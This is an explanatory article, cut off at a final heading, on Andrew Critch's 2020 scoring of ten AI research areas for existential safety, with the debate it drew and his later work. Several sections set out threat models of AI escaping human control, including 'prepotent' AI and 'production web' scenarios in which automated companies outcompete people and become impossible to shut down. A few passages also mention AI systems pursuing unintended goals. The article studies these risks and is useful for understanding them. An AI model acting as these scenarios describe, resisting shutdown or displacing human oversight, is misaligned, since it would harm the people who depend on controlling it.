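# Andrew Critch's 2020 ranking of AI research areas by their value for existential safety

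## The ten research areas and their scores

In his November 2020 essay *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten established areas of AI research. The main score measured how helpful further work in an area would be for preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Interpretability (making the reasoning of AI systems legible to people) and accountability (making people and institutions answerable for what machine-learning systems do) tied for the highest score, 8 out of 10. Preference learning, in which machines infer what people want, tied for the lowest, 1 out of 10, although it was then central to research on AI alignment.

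In 2013, Critch finished a doctorate on algebraic geometry applied to machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the theory of AI risk. When he wrote the essay, he was a full-time research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

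Critch posted the essay on 19 November 2020 to LessWrong, a discussion site, and to its sister site for technical work, the AI Alignment Forum. He wrote it for students and established AI researchers who were thinking of changing fields to reduce existential risk. Most of its views came from two years' work on a longer report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he and David Krueger published in June 2020. *ARCHES* describes 29 research directions without ranking them.

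Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he did not speak for any institution. He had formed the scores with "essentially zero deference to the judgement of other researchers", which he admitted was unusual in academia and likely to make the results more erratic. He hoped that a less polished piece would make other people less inhibited about the subject. He also said he was not an expert in science, technology and society, the discipline that studies how technologies and societies affect each other.

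Critch scored areas of research, not the people in them, because he wanted to criticise fields without publicly judging colleagues. He also scored areas as they stood, not the directions they might take. By an area he meant a topic on which groups of people already work and publish. Intent alignment means getting an AI system to *try* to do what someone wants, whether or not it succeeds. Critch found the idea interesting but gave it no score of its own because he thought there was too little published technical work to criticise. He also left out laws, books and films.

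### Terms and notation

Critch defines *existential safety* as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally at least as bad as extinction, so the term covers some futures in which people survive. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this was meant to differ from the usual idea of existential risk. Critch said it was not, but that he would prefer to reserve "existential risk" for threats to humanity's existence and call the wider class "existential-level". *AI safety* is broader still, because it includes risks of every size, down to the crash of one self-driving car.

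*Alignment*, in the narrow sense that Critch uses, means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a particular person or institution wants. An AI system that sets the rents a landlord would have chosen is aligned with the landlord, regardless of how those rents affect the tenants. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean developing AI as a whole in keeping with human values. Critch thinks that goal deserves a name, but that "alignment" is the wrong one, partly because technical researchers had already settled on the narrow meaning.

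A situation is *multipolar* when it involves many powerful actors, human or AI, and none has overall control, as with rival firms in a market. To describe such situations more exactly, Critch and Krueger give the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second, so "multi/single" means many humans and one AI system. A company or ministry can count as one human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person. Critch's essay adds "zero" as a possible number of humans, for research that models none, and puts each area under the simplest combination to which it applies.

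Two areas are *zero/single*, meaning that researchers model one machine and no people, as with a robot vacuum cleaner coping with an unfamiliar carpet. Researchers in out-of-distribution robustness try to keep AI systems from going wrong when conditions change, for instance between training and use. Those in agent foundations look for the basic definitions and theorems of agency, using decision theory, game theory and the theory of reasoners with limited computing power.

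A dozen robots that have to get past one another in a warehouse are an example of the *zero/multi* case. The only area in this category is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward to train several AI systems to interact and solve problems.

*Single/single* means one person and one machine, as when somebody asks a phone to plan the route home. Four areas fall under it:

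- Preference learning: representing what people want in a form that can guide an AI system's behaviour.
- Side-effect minimisation: general methods for making an AI system less likely to cause unintended effects while it pursues a task.
- Human–robot interaction: designing the ways in which people and machines, usually physical robots, deal with each other.
- Interpretability: making an AI system's reasoning and decisions easier for people to understand.

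Residents who share one automatic heating system have a *multi/single* problem, because they disagree about the temperature and the building can have only one. Fairness researchers alter or constrain learning systems so that their decisions meet some definition of fairness. Computational social choice is the study of algorithms, such as voting rules, that turn the information and behaviour of individuals into a group decision.

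An example of the *multi/multi* case is several drivers' navigation apps sending them all down the same side street. Critch places accountability in this category. No area in the essay falls under *single/multi*, in which one person directs several machines.

### The three measures

Critch scores each area from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect, and he estimates neglect at three dates.

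The *helpfulness score* depends on what services research in the area will probably lead to, and on whether those services will help existential safety. Critch also counts what people who don't share his aims are likely to do with the results. For example, advertisers and armies could use a published method for making machines cooperate better. An area can therefore score low even if a careful researcher could do a lot of good there.

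*Educational value* is an estimate of how much more effective a researcher who already cares about existential safety would become by studying an area or contributing to it. It excludes the value of teaching the subject to others and the value of the findings to the rest of the field.

The *neglect score* is Critch's estimate of how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed. Excitement about a topic does not lower the score directly, though he notes that it can attract people who later make progress. A busy field can still count as neglected if it needs much more progress. Critch found human–robot interaction hard to score because it was already well established, but he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. If he had judged it by its absolute size, he would have taken a point off each of its three neglect scores.

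Critch does not say what an area would have to achieve to score a 10, or whether a 0 for helpfulness would mean no effect or net harm.

### The scores

The order of the areas is Critch's, from least to most socially complex. The figures for 2030 are forecasts that he made in 2020.

| Area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
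| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
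| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch thought a typical interpretability contribution in 2020 was likely to help existential safety a great deal, and that a newcomer would learn a fair amount by making one. The field was still well short of where it needed to be, but he expected it to close most of the gap within ten years.

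Mean helpfulness rises with the number of humans modeled, from 2.0 for the three areas that model no human to 4.75 for the four single/single areas and 7.0 for the three with many humans. Critch says that his ordering by social complexity only roughly tracks importance and neglect. The single/single group illustrates this, with scores from 1 to 8 and a mean that would fall to about 3.7 without interpretability. The notation records the *simplest* setting to which an area applies, which is not necessarily where Critch thinks the work does the most good.

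Educational value does not follow the same pattern. Its means for the three groups are 6.0, 5.25 and 5.0, and it has almost no correlation with helpfulness across the ten areas (about 0.1). The gap between the two scores is largest for agent foundations (3 for helpfulness, 8 for education) and accountability (8 for helpfulness, 3 for education). By these scores, agent foundations would better suit a student who wants to learn how to think about existential risk, and accountability would better suit a researcher who wants to publish something useful next year.

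Every area's neglect score falls from 2015 to 2020 and again from 2020 to 2030, and the average drops from 6.5 to 4.6 and then to 2.8. Critch expected progress to be very uneven, with neglect scores in the 2020s falling by four points each for interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, but by one point for agent foundations.

### Combining the scores

Critch gives no rule for combining the three kinds of score to choose a field, and the ranking depends on the rule used. For example, an established researcher looking for useful work that is going undone could multiply helpfulness by neglect, while a student, who also benefits from learning, could add helpfulness to educational value.

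| Area | Helpfulness × 2020 neglect | Helpfulness × 2030 neglect | Helpfulness + educational value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accountability | 56 | 40 | 11 |
| Interpretability | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| Computational social choice | 35 | 28 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| Human–robot interaction | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Fairness | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
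| Out-of-distribution robustness | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 0 | 5 |

By the first rule, accountability leads in 2020 with 56, ahead of interpretability at 48 and social choice at 35. By the sum, interpretability and social choice lead with 14 each, human–robot interaction follows with 13, and accountability drops to 11, level with fairness and agent foundations. If Critch's forecast is right and his helpfulness scores still hold in 2030, interpretability will have fallen from second place to joint fifth by the first rule, because other people will have done much of the work. Someone starting a doctorate in 2020 therefore had reason to look at the 2030 column.

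Neither rule deserves much weight. Multiplication assumes that an 8 is worth twice a 4, which Critch never claims. It may also count how much work remains twice, because he explains the score for interpretability by what the research contributes "on the margin today", which suggests that helpfulness already partly reflects it. Addition lets a field make up for being of little use by being instructive. Still, preference learning and robustness stay in the last three places under all of these calculations, so whether they belong there depends on whether Critch's scores for them are right, not on how a reader weighs the measures.

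Raemon, the LessWrong contributor who chose Critch's essay for the site's curated list, wrote favourably about it in a later review of posts from 2020, but objected that the table's helpfulness scores do not distinguish fields that do little for existential safety from fields that do both good and harm. Raemon's example was agent foundations, whose score of 3 had been a surprise and which "turned out to be much more complex" in the text.

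The complaint is fair, because a single net score can hide large differences between fields. A field expected to do 3 points of good and no harm gets the same score as one expected to do 8 points of good and 5 of harm. A researcher's choice of project matters far more in the second field, since no project in the first will achieve much. Critch puts agent foundations in the second category. He writes that arbitrary contributions to it are not necessarily helpful, but that work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, likewise read agent foundations' score of 3 as a blend of very useful targeted applications and a risk of creating powerful harmful forces. Separate figures for expected good and expected harm would have distinguished these cases.

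## How the scores follow from a multipolar view of risk

The low score for preference learning looks strange to anyone who thinks the main danger is one powerful AI system pursuing the wrong goal, because teaching machines what people want would then be close to the centre of the problem. Critch thought the greater danger lay in the dealings of many people, companies, governments and AI systems with one another. He did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but four premises account for most of the scores:

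1. Most existential risk from AI comes from interactions among many people and many AI systems.
2. Solving alignment for one person and one system does not remove that risk.
3. Industry will supply whatever its customers pay for, so extra research on those things adds little safety.
4. Technical work helps most by anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling governance demands, which are social or political pressures for AI to have or avoid some effect on society as a whole.

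### Many people and many systems

Critch wrote that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems, and from people underestimating that complexity until it causes harm. In a reply to a commenter the following spring, he gave a "plurality" of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems having the wrong objectives for their users or creators. In another reply that spring, he gave the "majority" of his probability of AI-driven extinction to failures at the scale of a whole society. He offered no calculation for either estimate.

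Critch and Krueger had argued in *ARCHES* that even if one laboratory builds a powerful AI system first, there will soon be many such systems and many people seeking control over them. They called this the multiplicity thesis. If the first system reliably does what one client wants, outsiders will still want a share in controlling it because it affects them. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. Meanwhile, the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what the system can do will try to build their own. The thesis would fail if the first system gave its owners enough of a lead to stop everyone else, and some researchers who rank the areas differently expect such a lead.

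About half of Critch's motivation for writing the essay was his worry that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough in a multipolar world. An aligned system makes its user more effective, and he doubted that "turning up the volume" on everyone's agency would make society healthier. For example, two fishing companies with AI systems that follow instructions perfectly can still deplete the same sea, and the systems help them do it faster. Critch wanted developers to design systems from the start to fit into society, which meant making them transparent and their benefits and fairness easy for outsiders to see. Without those features, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured. He thought such designs were necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

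Critch knew that many alignment researchers, himself included, saw single/single work as a first step towards the larger problem. But he said that AI researchers had long reasoned the same way about capabilities, planning to make systems work first and make them safe and useful later. By 2020 many of them had come to think that their field had not looked far enough ahead, and he feared that alignment research was repeating the mistake.

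*ARCHES* was more tentative on this point. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view, in which existing institutions would cope with powerful single/single systems, much as governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that scientists had linked to ozone loss only 14 years earlier. They also described a pessimistic view, citing the First World War, when weapons advanced faster than military thinking, and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading algorithms made the US stock market plunge. They did not choose between these views and argued only that it would be wise to prepare technical solutions before society needed them.

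Their best argument for preparing was a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the fastest-growing parts of the economy were the polluting ones, they could wreck the environment very quickly. The harm in this example comes entirely from existing institutions running faster, since nobody acquires worse goals or a machine that doesn't follow instructions.

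These points alone don't justify a helpfulness score of 1 for preference learning. Critch and Krueger expected single/single research to improve people's understanding of the more complicated cases, and a useful first step would normally earn more than one point out of ten. The low score also depends on Critch's view that companies have strong reason to fund preference learning and robustness research themselves, because they cannot sell products that get customers' preferences wrong or break down in unfamiliar conditions. He thinks additional research in those areas mostly leads companies to release products sooner.

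No customer pays for existential safety. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger gives the example of a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The developer would keep the profit, but the risk would be shared by everyone. Economists call such a risk an externality, meaning a harm to people other than those the system serves, and they call safety from it a common good.

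Critch could rate an area highly even when companies had a commercial interest in it. He expected them to invest heavily in interpretability, because developers work faster when they understand their own systems, but he still ranked it joint first. He cared whether the work also helped people other than the buyer and seller. He warned that he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if commercial or military aims came to dominate it.

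### Governance demands

Critch's examples of governance demands include "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". A person can satisfy a consumer demand, such as one for better translation, by switching to another product, but cannot lower the chance of human extinction that way. As an example of a company responding to a governance demand, Critch cites Twitter, which had recently decided to maintain a policy on civic integrity under pressure from its employees and the surrounding society.

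Research matters here because lawmakers and professional bodies rarely require what they believe to be impossible. Suppose that the public will one day want automated companies to show that their dealings with each other do not harm outsiders. On Critch's account, a computer scientist can influence what happens as follows:

1. The scientist *anticipates* the demand and starts work on ways to meet it. Critch had in mind demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years.
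2. The scientist publishes solutions, even partial ones, that show the demand to be feasible. This *legitimises* it, in the sense that people come to expect it to become a legal or professional standard, and know that others expect the same.
3. When political pressure builds, regulators can write a requirement that sounds reasonable.
4. A company adopts the technique and *fulfils* the demand. In doing so it breaks ranks with any competitors who have said that nobody could.

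Timing matters at the third step. If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim, either as a tactic or because their engineers believe it, that the demand is impossible to meet and therefore illegitimate. That claim is harder to sustain when the algorithms are one year away, and harder still when they already exist, though Critch grants that companies could keep making it even then. Research can therefore improve safety years before any company uses the results, by narrowing the gap between what the public asks for and what engineers can deliver.

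Critch says researchers should not oversell a technique to support a regulation they favour, even where exaggeration would make the demand for regulation look more legitimate. He wants them to look for solutions that would raise confidence when described "broadly and truthfully". The mechanism depends on people treating published demonstrations as good evidence of what companies can do, and exaggeration would lead them to stop doing so. A law based on an oversold technique will also fail as soon as companies try to comply with it, though Critch does not make this point.

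Critch called this the most important kind of work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He saw research on fairness and interpretability as a response to existing demands, and computational social choice as preparation for a coming demand, which he considered "even more important". Yet he gave interpretability 8 for helpfulness and social choice 7. Interpretability has other uses that add to its score, so he did not calculate helpfulness from governance demands alone.

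The mechanism also removes only one obstacle to regulation, since a technique can be ready and truthfully described while no government is willing to require it. The commenter William_S asked for worked examples of future demands that would stall for lack of research, and the essay has few. Other commenters doubted that every popular demand deserves support, or that better oversight has to wait for new algorithms. Both objections count most against the accountability score.

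### Scoring an area by its uses

An area's social complexity does not determine its score. Critch gave interpretability, a single/single area, 8, but gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2, even though it studies the interaction of AI systems, which in his view is close to the source of most of the risk.

Critch's fear of multi-agent systems counts against multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the field typically produces more of them. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He thought even research on cooperation had this problem, because machines that cooperate well with each other may have less need to deal with people. The field's educational value is higher, because researchers see at first hand how hard it is to make many systems behave well together.

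Interpretability methods for inspecting one AI system can help many people besides its user. Developers make fewer mistakes about what they have built, and outsiders can hold them accountable, perhaps before any harm occurs. Although interpretability is single/single research, Critch thought its most important use might be in a multi/multi setting, between institutions. For example, a government has better grounds for signing a treaty about a rival's AI systems if it can see how they reach their decisions than if it has to rely on the rival's assurances.

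The likely users of the research also explain the scores at either end of the table. Critch expected advertisers and product designers to be the main users of preference learning, and he expected accountability research to help the public and its regulators control technology companies. But the premises explain the order of the areas better than the gaps between their scores. A reader could accept all four premises and still give preference learning a 3 or multi-agent reinforcement learning a 4. In a comment on the essay, Christiano suspected that most of its unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are, and the essay gives no numbers for checking those estimates.

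### From *ARCHES* to the production web

*ARCHES* set out the general picture of risk five months before Critch published the scores. He wanted it to show the many ways different kinds of AI research bear on existential safety, and to introduce the idea of *prepotent* AI. Such AI would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to try.

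A prepotent system need not be more generally intelligent than people. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI technology might become prepotent by replicating quickly, or through skill at science or at manipulating people. Critch and Krueger argue that such a technology would probably be fatal to humanity unless people took great care over it. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large and irreversible changes to the Earth would therefore make it unlivable for people first.

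*ARCHES* classifies the ways a fatal prepotent technology could come into use according to the role its developers play. They might fail to recognise that it is prepotent, fail to recognise that it is misaligned, lose control of its release, or release it on purpose. There might also be no single group of developers, because several groups each contributed something that was harmless alone. Critch and Krueger then list social conditions that make these events more likely, including careless races between developers and the gradual weakening of human abilities through reliance on machines.

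Another of these conditions is the economic displacement of people. In this scenario, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions, perhaps first in finance and supply chains and later in mining and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without human help. People then have nothing to offer in trade and no way to influence what the corporations do. The machine economy as a whole has become prepotent without anyone deciding to build it.

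Critch and Krueger explicitly declined to prioritise, and the space they gave to each kind of problem does not indicate Critch's later ranking. Twelve of their 29 research directions concern one person and one AI system, and only four concern many people and many AI systems.

Critch published the ranking in November 2020. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, he acknowledged that the essay with the scores had stressed settings with many actors "without concrete extinction scenarios". He then supplied several, most of them versions of what he called the production web.

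In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software can also do the managers' jobs, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing do business fastest with each other, and soon they can supply all their own needs. They also provide people with abundant cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. Regulators cannot follow the companies' transactions, and even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

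Critch then varied the details, so that in one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce rewards whoever takes the next step. He called this pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out each part. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the person in front may change several times. Sometimes it is easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

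People who blame the individual companies for the disaster in this example will want to give each one strong preferences against harming people, while those who blame the competition between them will want to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for the companies to deal with each other. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and perhaps necessary, but he worried that researchers who thought technically about existential risk were neglecting the second.

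The stories strengthen the case for the scores in one respect, by describing how the human race could die out without any single person or machine causing it. Readers of the November essay had to take that possibility largely on trust. The stories also show where research might have made a difference. Regulators might have caught the problem while people could still act if they had been able to understand the companies' decisions, or if the legal standard had covered more than consumer welfare. Interpretability and accountability, Critch's two highest-scoring areas, bear directly on those failures.

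The stories are weak support for the scores, however. Critch published them four months after the scores to illustrate a view he already held, so they are not independent evidence for it. The displacement scenario in *ARCHES* does show that he had the main idea before he ranked anything. But the scenario has no probability attached, and it gives no reason to score one area 8 and another 6. It also does not show that better voting rules or fairness methods would have changed the outcome.

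The story also depends on firms adopting the most efficient option whenever one appears. A LessWrong reviewer who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI risk still found this unconvincing, because large companies can survive for a long time while inefficient and customers may object to automation. Other readers asked why companies aligned with their human owners would let those owners die, a question central to the dispute over where the risk lies.

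### Later restatements

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, made the argument more formally. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had earlier modeled the relationship between humanity and all its machines as one between a single human and a single machine. He and Critch now wrote that this "monolithic view of AI technology is not enough", because safety requires analysis at many scales at once. They sorted society-wide harms from AI into six types by who was responsible and what they intended. One type covers harm for which no unified group is mainly accountable. In the other five, an identifiable creator misjudges how large or how harmful the effects will be, ignores the harm, or intends it, whether as a criminal or on behalf of a state.

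The production web is Critch and Russell's main example of harm without an accountable creator. In their version, the companies imitate the goals of human business leaders, including market share and social status, whereas the companies in the 2021 version roughly maximised production. The story therefore depends less on a crude objective. Critch and Russell also explain more exactly why people lose control. Competition pushes companies to automate their own work and to prefer automated partners, which close deals faster. People cannot agree on when to slow down. Once the companies can trade in a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people.

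Critch and Russell look more to government for a remedy. They call for regulatory foresight and new norms of behaviour for interacting systems, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent. People can't notice a trace of lead in one meal, but small amounts add up, so a public body has to test for it. They note that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms when they wrote. They still see a role for technical research alongside policy, but their paper does not rank research areas.

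In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) returned to the question behind the scores. He argued that no field of AI research is certain to help humanity, including technical safety and alignment, though many researchers would like to find one so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Companies use almost every advance in controlling AI systems to ship products sooner, and whether an advance helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He also conceded that faster progress is not always bad, which weakens one of his reasons for scoring alignment research so low.

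The standard Critch set in 2024 applies his 2020 reasoning more strictly, and it makes the 2020 table harder to use. If companies, governments or armies come to use a field's results differently, its score should change. In 2020 Critch called interpretability "a pretty robustly safe and valuable career move" for new researchers. Under the 2024 standard, a researcher would have to keep checking that advice against the actual users of the work.

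Later in 2024, Critch explained in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* why he had moved into health technology. He again describes a danger like the production web, in which one industry after another automates until together they can sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out as a result. He responded by trying to strengthen industries that exist to care for human beings, because they have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. His view of the risk was the same, but in 2020 he had looked to research that would make regulation feasible, and now he was trying to change what companies want to sell.

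*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Critch wrote with the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, again describes a machine economy that kills people without anyone intending it. Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. This is one of five routes to extinction in the paper, and in the other four a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intends to kill. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate which route is most likely, and they leave out remedies because any remedy raises the political question of who should have the power to enforce it.

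## Preference learning and robustness: 1 out of 10

Critch gave preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness the lowest helpfulness scores in his table, although many alignment researchers in 2020 considered both areas essential. He did agree that preference learning helps with alignment.

### How the methods work

It is hard to write down what people want as a formula that a machine can follow, and much easier to say which of two results is better. The most common form of preference learning takes advantage of this in three steps:

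1. An AI system produces two or more outputs for the same request, such as two summaries of a news article, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers use thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any output a score.
3. Engineers train the first system by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing its outputs its *policy*.

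The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, engineers usually assume that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores then mean a 50% chance that the person picks A, a one-point lead for A means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Engineers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score outputs nobody has looked at, which matters because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people have time to give. In the third step, engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original system, because otherwise training tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

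In 2017, Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour.

Machine-learning systems learn from a sample of cases, and good test results show only that they work well on similar cases. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to work well on different ones. For instance, a system trained to read chest X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do badly on images from another's. Some researchers try to make systems less sensitive to such changes, while others try to detect unfamiliar inputs so that the system can pass them to a person. A simple detector from 2016 checks the system's confidence in its best answer, which tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, but this method fails when the system is confident in a wrong answer.

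Training on human preferences has its own robustness problem. The reward model learns from people's judgements of one set of outputs, but the policy produces different outputs as it improves.

### Why Critch scored them so low

Critch gave both areas a 1 mainly because he expected companies to do the research anyway and to use it to release products sooner. He also complained that robustness researchers seldom think at length about society or human values, which makes the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of the technology it helps to build. He named the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as the exception, whose 2018 paper on robust AI and robust human organisations had eight citations when Critch wrote.

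Christiano called the complaint about blindness plausible, but he did not see how it lowered the value of the field's results, as opposed to the value of what a newcomer would learn from the people in it.

Critch gave both areas 4 out of 10 for educational value. Studying preference learning teaches a researcher how a machine might represent what people want, including their wish to go on existing, in a form it can act on. Robustness is useful for thinking about society as a whole, because society has to survive in conditions that it keeps changing. Critch gave the example of an AI system that has safely performed an operation, such as taking over a task from a person, the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting. It is hard to know whether the system will be safe a million times if the setting keeps changing.

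Christiano pointed out that the field basically exists to answer this question. Researchers can check whether a system has some desirable property only while they are training it, and they want it to keep the property afterwards. Christiano suggested that Critch might still rate the field so low because he thinks keeping the property is the easy part and checking for it is much harder, or because he thinks robustness researchers make no real progress on keeping it. Christiano thought this was at the core of the disagreement and that Critch had said little about it. He added that many people have the opposite intuition and expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if it had shown up in training.

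### From preference learning to alignment research

Critch also called alignment research as a whole "generally unhelpful to existential safety" for the same reasons. He argued that better alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about their use.

Critch considered two other ways alignment research might help and rejected both, which left only its educational value. First, alignment might serve as a metaphor, since people who have thought about fitting one machine to one person's wishes may be better at thinking about how to fit the effects of all AI technology to human existence. He objected that the metaphor leaves out interactions among many agents, which he thought would produce the existential risks that are hardest to resolve. Second, people might use aligned systems directly to govern powerful AI technologies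 designed to make the world safer. He thought this amounted to taking over the world in the name of safety, and that lots of people should not be encouraged to try it.

Critch was nervous about posting this on the Alignment Forum, but did so because he saw a parallel with 2011. That year, a talk by the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng convinced him that deep learning would take off and, contrary to Ng's opinion, would then need a lot of alignment work to make it safe. AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. In 2020 he had the same worry about alignment itself. He expected it to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on "AI civility", which many alignment researchers thought redundant or premature. The parallel is a good reason to start early on the social problem, but a weaker reason to give alignment a low score, because he had been right to call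 for alignment work in 2011 and it was still unfinished in 2020.

Two commenters thought Critch had overlooked the most obvious way for alignment to help. In what Christiano called a standard argument, AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers who can better control what their systems try to do are less likely to build such a system. Christiano also thought Critch had moved too quickly from using aligned systems to taking over the world, since such systems could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

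Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a similar point. He cited arguments, which he associated with the early AI risk writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that powerful systems are hard to align and that failing to align them could be an existential catastrophe. According to these arguments, alignment is hard either because people cannot specify the right objective or because training may produce a system that pursues a different one. Filan wrote that anyone who accepts this should regard alignment as necessary, though not sufficient, for existential safety.

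Critch can accept that alignment is necessary and still give it a low score. Aircraft need engines, but one more engine designer does little for air safety if airlines already refuse to buy engines that fail. Filan's point justifies a higher score only if there is a serious chance that companies will release powerful systems before aligning them properly.

### Release dates

Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming a company releases a system once it is reliable enough. Under that rule, research on reliability brings the release date forward but does not make the released product more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several kinds of quality together, for instance by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total. Extra research on reliability would then make the released product more reliable but slower.

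Suppose that a system starts with 4 points of reliability and 2 of speed, and gains one point of each every year. Researchers find a way to raise its starting reliability by two points. The table shows what happens under each rule, and under a third rule in which a rival's launch sets the date.

| Release rule | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 8 | Year 4, reliability 8 | Year 2, reliability 8 |
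| Reliability plus speed reaches 12 | Year 3, reliability 7 | Year 2, reliability 8 |
| A rival's launch fixes the date at year 3 | Year 3, reliability 7 | Year 3, reliability 9 |

Under the first rule, the public gets an equally reliable product two years earlier, with a speed of 4 instead of 6. Under the second, it gets a more reliable product one year earlier, with a speed of 4 instead of 5. Even Christiano's rule therefore has the drawback Critch feared, but it also has a benefit.

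Critch replied the following spring that Christiano had read him correctly. He thought reliability dominated real decisions about releasing technology so much that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. Progress on robustness, he wrote, "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He added that he was not telling people to fear the research for that reason, and that he would oppose censoring it. He meant only that it did little directly for humanity's long-term future.

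The two positions differ in degree. If reliability counted nine times as much as speed in the company's total, the two extra points would bring release forward by 1.8 years and raise reliability by 0.2. Giving reliability more weight brings the result closer to Critch's. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered evidence about how much weight companies give it.

Critch's own account of competition is a reason to take the third rule seriously. A company that is afraid of losing its market may release whatever it has when its rival does, in which case all the extra research goes into making the product more reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the internal system it uses to judge how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements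 if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Critch's two reasons for the low scores are also in some tension. He says that companies would do this research anyway, and that doing more of it speeds up releases. But an outside researcher can speed up releases, and so do harm, only by making discoveries sooner than companies would have. Both reasons can be partly true if outside work arrives a little ahead of the industry's own. In that case the harm is small too, and the case for a 1 depends on the benefit being close to zero.

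### Whether companies will align their systems well enough

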